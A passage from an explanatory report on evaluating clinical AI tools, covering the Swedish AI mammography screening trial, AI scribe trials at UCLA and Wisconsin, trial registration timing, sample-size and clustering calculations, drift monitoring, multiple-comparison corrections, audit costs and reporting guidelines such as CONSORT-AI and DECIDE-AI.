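| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | Secondary | First 80,000 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | Primary | All 105,915 | 1.55 | 1.76 |

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues looked at the quick measures first, partly to decide whether the trial could safely continue. They had decided in advance that they could stop it if AI-supported screening found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women. It found twice that many, so they continued to the primary outcome.

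Radiologists in the AI group did 44 percent fewer readings, but nobody timed the readings. Lång and colleagues assumed 50 readings an hour in both groups to estimate a saving of 4.6 months of one radiologist's work. Radiologists in the AI group viewed roughly the riskiest 30 percent of examinations without the software's marks and then again with them, so their average reading may have taken longer.

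Finding more cancers is not clearly a benefit. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, AI-supported screening found 60 cancers that had not yet invaded surrounding tissue, compared with 38 without AI, and some of these might never have caused harm. By the end of the trial, detection had reached 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review. AI therefore found 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000. On these estimates, AI-supported screening prevented about one interval cancer for every seven extra cancers it found. The other six may be cancers that the next screening would have caught or that never needed treatment.

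The interval-cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers set out to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse by more than a margin fixed beforehand. Their margin was 20 percent more interval cancers, a ratio of 1.20, and the top of the confidence interval fell just below it. The same data would have failed the test with a 15 percent margin. The trial is good evidence that AI-supported reading is about as safe as reading by two radiologists, but it doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

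### What a registration date proves

A useless tool tested on eight unrelated secondary outcomes has about a one in three chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of reaching the usual significance threshold on at least one of them. If the primary outcome fails and the researchers present that secondary outcome as the main finding, readers will think the chance of a false result was one in twenty. Readers can detect the switch by comparing the published paper with the trial registry, where researchers record their outcomes publicly with a date. The secondary finding may still be true, but it needs a new trial in which it is the primary outcome.

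The UCLA scribe trial, which had eight secondary outcomes, kept time in notes as its primary outcome even though DAX failed on it. The team states on ClinicalTrials.Veeva that it "pre-registered the initiative", but according to Syfrah, the registration entry became public on January 27, 2025, more than three weeks after the trial's last day of scribe use.

UCLA researchers later examined what patients thought of their doctors' communication. *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience* was entered in ISRCTN, a public trial registry, in January 2026, about seven months after the last patient survey. Its primary outcome is a score from 0 to 100 based on four questions, such as whether the doctor listened carefully. The researchers call the work a retrospective secondary analysis, so it was not part of the original plan.

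Even this late registration restricts what the researchers can claim, because it commits them to comparing both scribes together against the control group and labels the results for heavy users and other subgroups as exploratory. But we can't tell from the dates whether anyone looked at the surveys before writing the entry. A study of patients' views of clinicians' empathy avoided this doubt. According to Syfrah, its registration listed empathy as a primary outcome and became public in July 2024, two months before the first participant joined.

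A registry entry that lists only "burnout" or "time" leaves researchers free to choose a scale, a period or a rule for extreme values later. In the preprint of the playbook, the Wisconsin trial team planned to drop the top 2 percent of time measurements from its routine monitoring as implausible. The trial's main estimate kept such values, and the reported saving in work outside work depended heavily on the top 3 percent. Registering one rule beforehand for both the monitoring and the trial would have produced a single figure.

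### Four domains missing from scribe evaluations

Ekstrom's October 2026 comparison of six published implementations is the basis of a proposed framework for evaluating scribes. For each implementation, Ekstrom recorded whether researchers had measured each area systematically (with a validated questionnaire, objective data or a structured audit), only through informal impressions, or not at all. No implementation had systematic measurements of the four areas the framework adds to efficiency and satisfaction.

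Communication between patient and clinician is the easiest of these to add. Ekstrom suggests the Communication Assessment Tool, a set of 14 questions patients answer about their doctor, or the communication questions in CAHPS, a standard American patient survey. The UCLA analysis of patients' views uses CAHPS. Three of the six implementations had collected only impressions.

A measure of narrative should assess whether the note preserves the patient's story, including the order of symptoms, what the patient thinks is wrong and what is happening at home. No instrument measures this well yet. Ekstrom recommends starting with the PDQI-9, a general scale of note quality, and comparing AI notes with the same clinician's earlier notes, with colleagues' notes and with a transcript. A transcript alone would provide no human baseline.

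Measures of reasoning assess whether clinicians, especially trainees, keep the skills that writing notes may build. Ekstrom proposes following trainees from the start of their programme and testing them at intervals with the AI switched off. This could take five to seven years, which Ekstrom admits is unrealistic for many programmes.

To measure equity, researchers check whether the scribe works as well for patients who speak another language, have an accent or use an interpreter. Ekstrom suggests that hospitals with suitable patients draw at least 30 percent of the visits they study from those not held in English. To find where in the process errors arise, researchers would check the transcript for wrong words, then whether the software credited remarks to the right speaker, and finally the note for omissions.

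One reviewer chose and classified the six implementations, and nobody checked the decisions. Readers can still verify that these six publications don't report the four areas, but the review can't show how common the gap is. It included only studies that reported on paperwork, burnout, satisfaction, note quality or errors, so a study of communication alone would have been excluded.

The UCLA and Wisconsin trials seem to meet Ekstrom's criteria and appeared five months before the final search, but neither is among the six included studies, none of which is randomized. Ekstrom's text also states that all six measured time or satisfaction systematically, but the accompanying table marks one as measuring neither. A second reviewer would probably have caught this.

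Ekstrom presents harm in these areas as a possibility to test, so the framework is more useful as a list of effects to consider than as a description of the field.

### How many visits a treatment effect needs

The Massachusetts study of check-ups found 17 percent lower odds of a depression code, prescription or referral with an AI scribe. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its scribe reduces treatment by the same proportion, and that clinicians now treat a condition at 10 percent of visits. An odds ratio of 0.83 would lower this to 8.44 percent. The number of visits needed in each group is roughly

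n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two treatment rates, 1.96 sets the usual 5 percent threshold for false positives and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall. The answer is about 5,400 visits per group. Rounding the lower rate to 8.4 percent before calculating gives 5,100, because the result is very sensitive to the difference between the rates.

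This assumes that every visit is independent, but visits to the same clinician tend to resemble one another. Some doctors prescribe readily and others rarely do. Researchers therefore multiply the number of visits by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of visits per clinician and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between clinicians. If ρ is 0.03 and each clinician contributes 100 visits, the multiplier is nearly 4, and the hospital needs about 21,500 visits from 215 clinicians in each group. Collecting more visits from the same people helps less and less. Even with unlimited visits per clinician, the trial would need more than 160 clinicians in each group.

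The UCLA trial had about 24,000 visits per group but only about 80 physicians. At the same ρ, those visits provide as much information about treatment as roughly 2,400 independent visits, less than half of what the hospital needs. Comparing each physician's treatment rate with their own past rate would make an effect easier to detect, but low uptake would far outweigh that gain. If clinicians used the scribe in a third of visits and it affected only those visits, the overall rate would fall only to about 9.5 percent. Detecting that drop takes about 51,000 visits per group before adjusting for clustering.

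Time is much easier to study than treatment. Every note yields a measurement, and researchers can compare each physician with their own earlier average, which removes most of the difference between fast and slow writers. Judging by its confidence intervals, the two-month UCLA trial had an 80 percent chance of detecting a cut of about 11 percent in note time. A short trial therefore tends to show the effect on time clearly but leave the effect on treatment uncertain, even when treatment matters more.

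This makes "no significant change in treatment" weak reassurance after a two-month pilot. To get a clearer answer, a hospital can pool its data with other hospitals, run a longer trial with more clinicians, or use the Swedish method of stating the largest acceptable harm and testing whether the data rule it out.

### Checking for drift every two weeks

The vendor can update a scribe at any time, so the Wisconsin team monitored for drift, meaning changes after the evaluation had begun. According to *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*, every two weeks they examined the latest month of data on time in notes, work outside work and the share of notes written with the scribe.

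The check was a small difference-in-differences analysis of how each measure changed between the first and last two weeks of the month, with trial participants still waiting for the scribe as the comparison group. A significant difference led to a search for the cause and a discussion with the health system's managers. Once everyone had the scribe, there was no comparison group, so the check could no longer distinguish the effect of a software update from that of a busy season.

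The most serious problem was with the accuracy of diagnosis codes, which none of the three monitored measures covered. During the pilot in summer 2024, the health system simplified its note template and removed an automatic list of the visit's diagnoses. The share of diagnosis codes with supporting evidence in the note then fell from 79 to 35 percent. The vendor had not caused the problem. Professional coders and other staff discovered it by reviewing 797 visits by hand, and the share returned to 80 percent with a revised template that restored the list.

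The monitoring could also miss large changes in the measures it did cover. Around the template change, time in notes rose by 0.43 hours a day, but the interval ran from a fall of 0.05 hours to a rise of 0.91. The team checked 13 overlapping windows and corrected for the number of tests. If that meant 39 tests (three measures in each window), a result needed a p-value below about 0.0013. With as much noise as in the pilot, time in notes would then have had to rise by about 47 minutes a day to trigger a review, twice what the scribe saved in the trial. The trial had more clinicians than the pilot, which would have made the check more sensitive, but Consultant360's report that researchers observed no drift during the trial is still only modest reassurance.

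Such a strict threshold makes little sense when the only consequence is a review. Without the correction, 39 tests would produce about two false alarms, which would lead to a few extra meetings, while a missed problem could affect thousands of notes.

A software update can change how an AI tool affects care. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of a mammography program. The Swedish trial used the older one. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening, and the older version to 87.1 percent. In the trial, the risk score determined whether a second radiologist read the images, so an update would change which women received the extra reading.

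Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers could test new versions of the AI on them and compare the results with the women's outcomes. A hospital could similarly record a few acted visits, run the recordings through its scribe each month, and compare the drafts.

### More measures bring more false alarms

If a tool has no effect and a study tests ten unrelated measures at the 5 percent threshold, the probability of at least one significant result is about 40 percent. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the ten measures needs a p-value of 0.005 or less. This limits false positives but misses many real effects.

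For their ten secondary outcomes, Afshar and Baumann used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results reported as significant. Researchers rank the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the first with 0.005, the second with 0.010, and so on up to 0.050 for the tenth. They find the largest p-value that is below its threshold, then count that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant. If the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012 and 0.019 and the rest are above 0.05, four results are significant under this procedure, compared with two under Bonferroni's.

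Ranked testing avoids dividing the significance threshold among outcomes. Researchers register the outcomes in order of importance, test each at the full 5 percent, and stop at the first failure, treating any later outcomes as exploratory. Had the UCLA researchers ranked time in notes first and the Mini-Z second, DAX would have failed the first test, and its Mini-Z improvement would have counted as exploratory. With the Mini-Z first, DAX would have passed that test and then failed on time. Researchers must register the order in advance because otherwise they could look at the data and then choose an order that made DAX pass or fail its first test.

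Correcting for multiple comparisons protects against false claims of benefit, but it also makes real harm harder to detect. For balancing measures, which track unintended harm, it is better to report the confidence interval and investigate if it extends past the limit on acceptable harm set beforehand.

### Surveys, audits and their cost

Extra measures also take up staff time, and clinicians with too much paperwork may resent another questionnaire. Health systems can avoid much of this burden by using data they already collect. The UCLA analysis of patients' views required no new surveys. The Wisconsin trial reused the employer's well-being survey, and participants completed 99.7 percent of the questionnaires.

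Existing data can be too general to measure the stated benefit, though. AMIA's *Patient Perspectives on Ambient AI* (2026), a conference abstract, reports no significant association between scribe use and patients' willingness to recommend the clinic in about 50,000 patient surveys. Patients recommend clinics for many reasons, including parking and waiting times, so this is weak evidence about whether doctors listened better or worse. Ekstrom's cheapest option is to add a single communication question to a survey that patients already receive.

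Audits take more time. In the Wisconsin pilot, professional coders spent 598 hours checking diagnosis codes, so the team built a language model to take over. The model's scores for how well notes supported their codes had a 0.97 correlation with the coders' scores, but it found only 66 percent of the diagnoses they found. Such a model is good enough to pick out suspicious notes for a person to read, but not to replace the coders.

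Hospitals can also audit a sample. If reviewers find no serious error in 300 randomly chosen notes, the true rate is probably below 1 percent. Ekstrom suggests that individual clinicians write their own brief version of one note in 20 before reading the draft, but this would use up much of the time a scribe saves. A physician with 45 notes a week who took four and a half minutes for each extra version would spend about ten minutes a week on them. The scribe would save about 17 minutes a week at the 23 seconds per note that Nabla saved on average at UCLA. Most small practices would do better to follow another of Ekstrom's proposals and send a few notes to a shared audit run by a specialist society.

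### What reporting guidelines ask for

Two guidelines cover much of the reporting, but neither specifies which outcome to choose. CONSORT is the standard checklist for reports of randomized trials, and CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, adds 14 items on AI. Under CONSORT, researchers should define their primary and secondary outcomes in advance and explain any later changes. The AI items add that they should name the software version, describe the tool's inputs and outputs, explain how people use the output and what skills they need, and report any analysis of errors or explain why they did none.

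DECIDE-AI, from 2022, is a reporting guideline for small, early studies of AI tools that support clinical decisions, before a large trial. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Researchers should describe the setting and users, how the tool fits into daily work, how closely people followed its advice, any changes to the tool during the study, and any errors and safety problems. Ekstrom used its items on workflow and safety monitoring for scribes, but not its outcomes, which centre on the accuracy of decisions and do not suit a tool that writes notes.

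A study could follow both guidelines and still measure only time in notes. For scribes, the guidelines are most useful in practice for their requirements about versions and errors. The Wisconsin preprint identifies its software as the version generally available on October 10, 2024. A date is less precise than a version number, but a hospital can use it to ask the vendor what has changed since.
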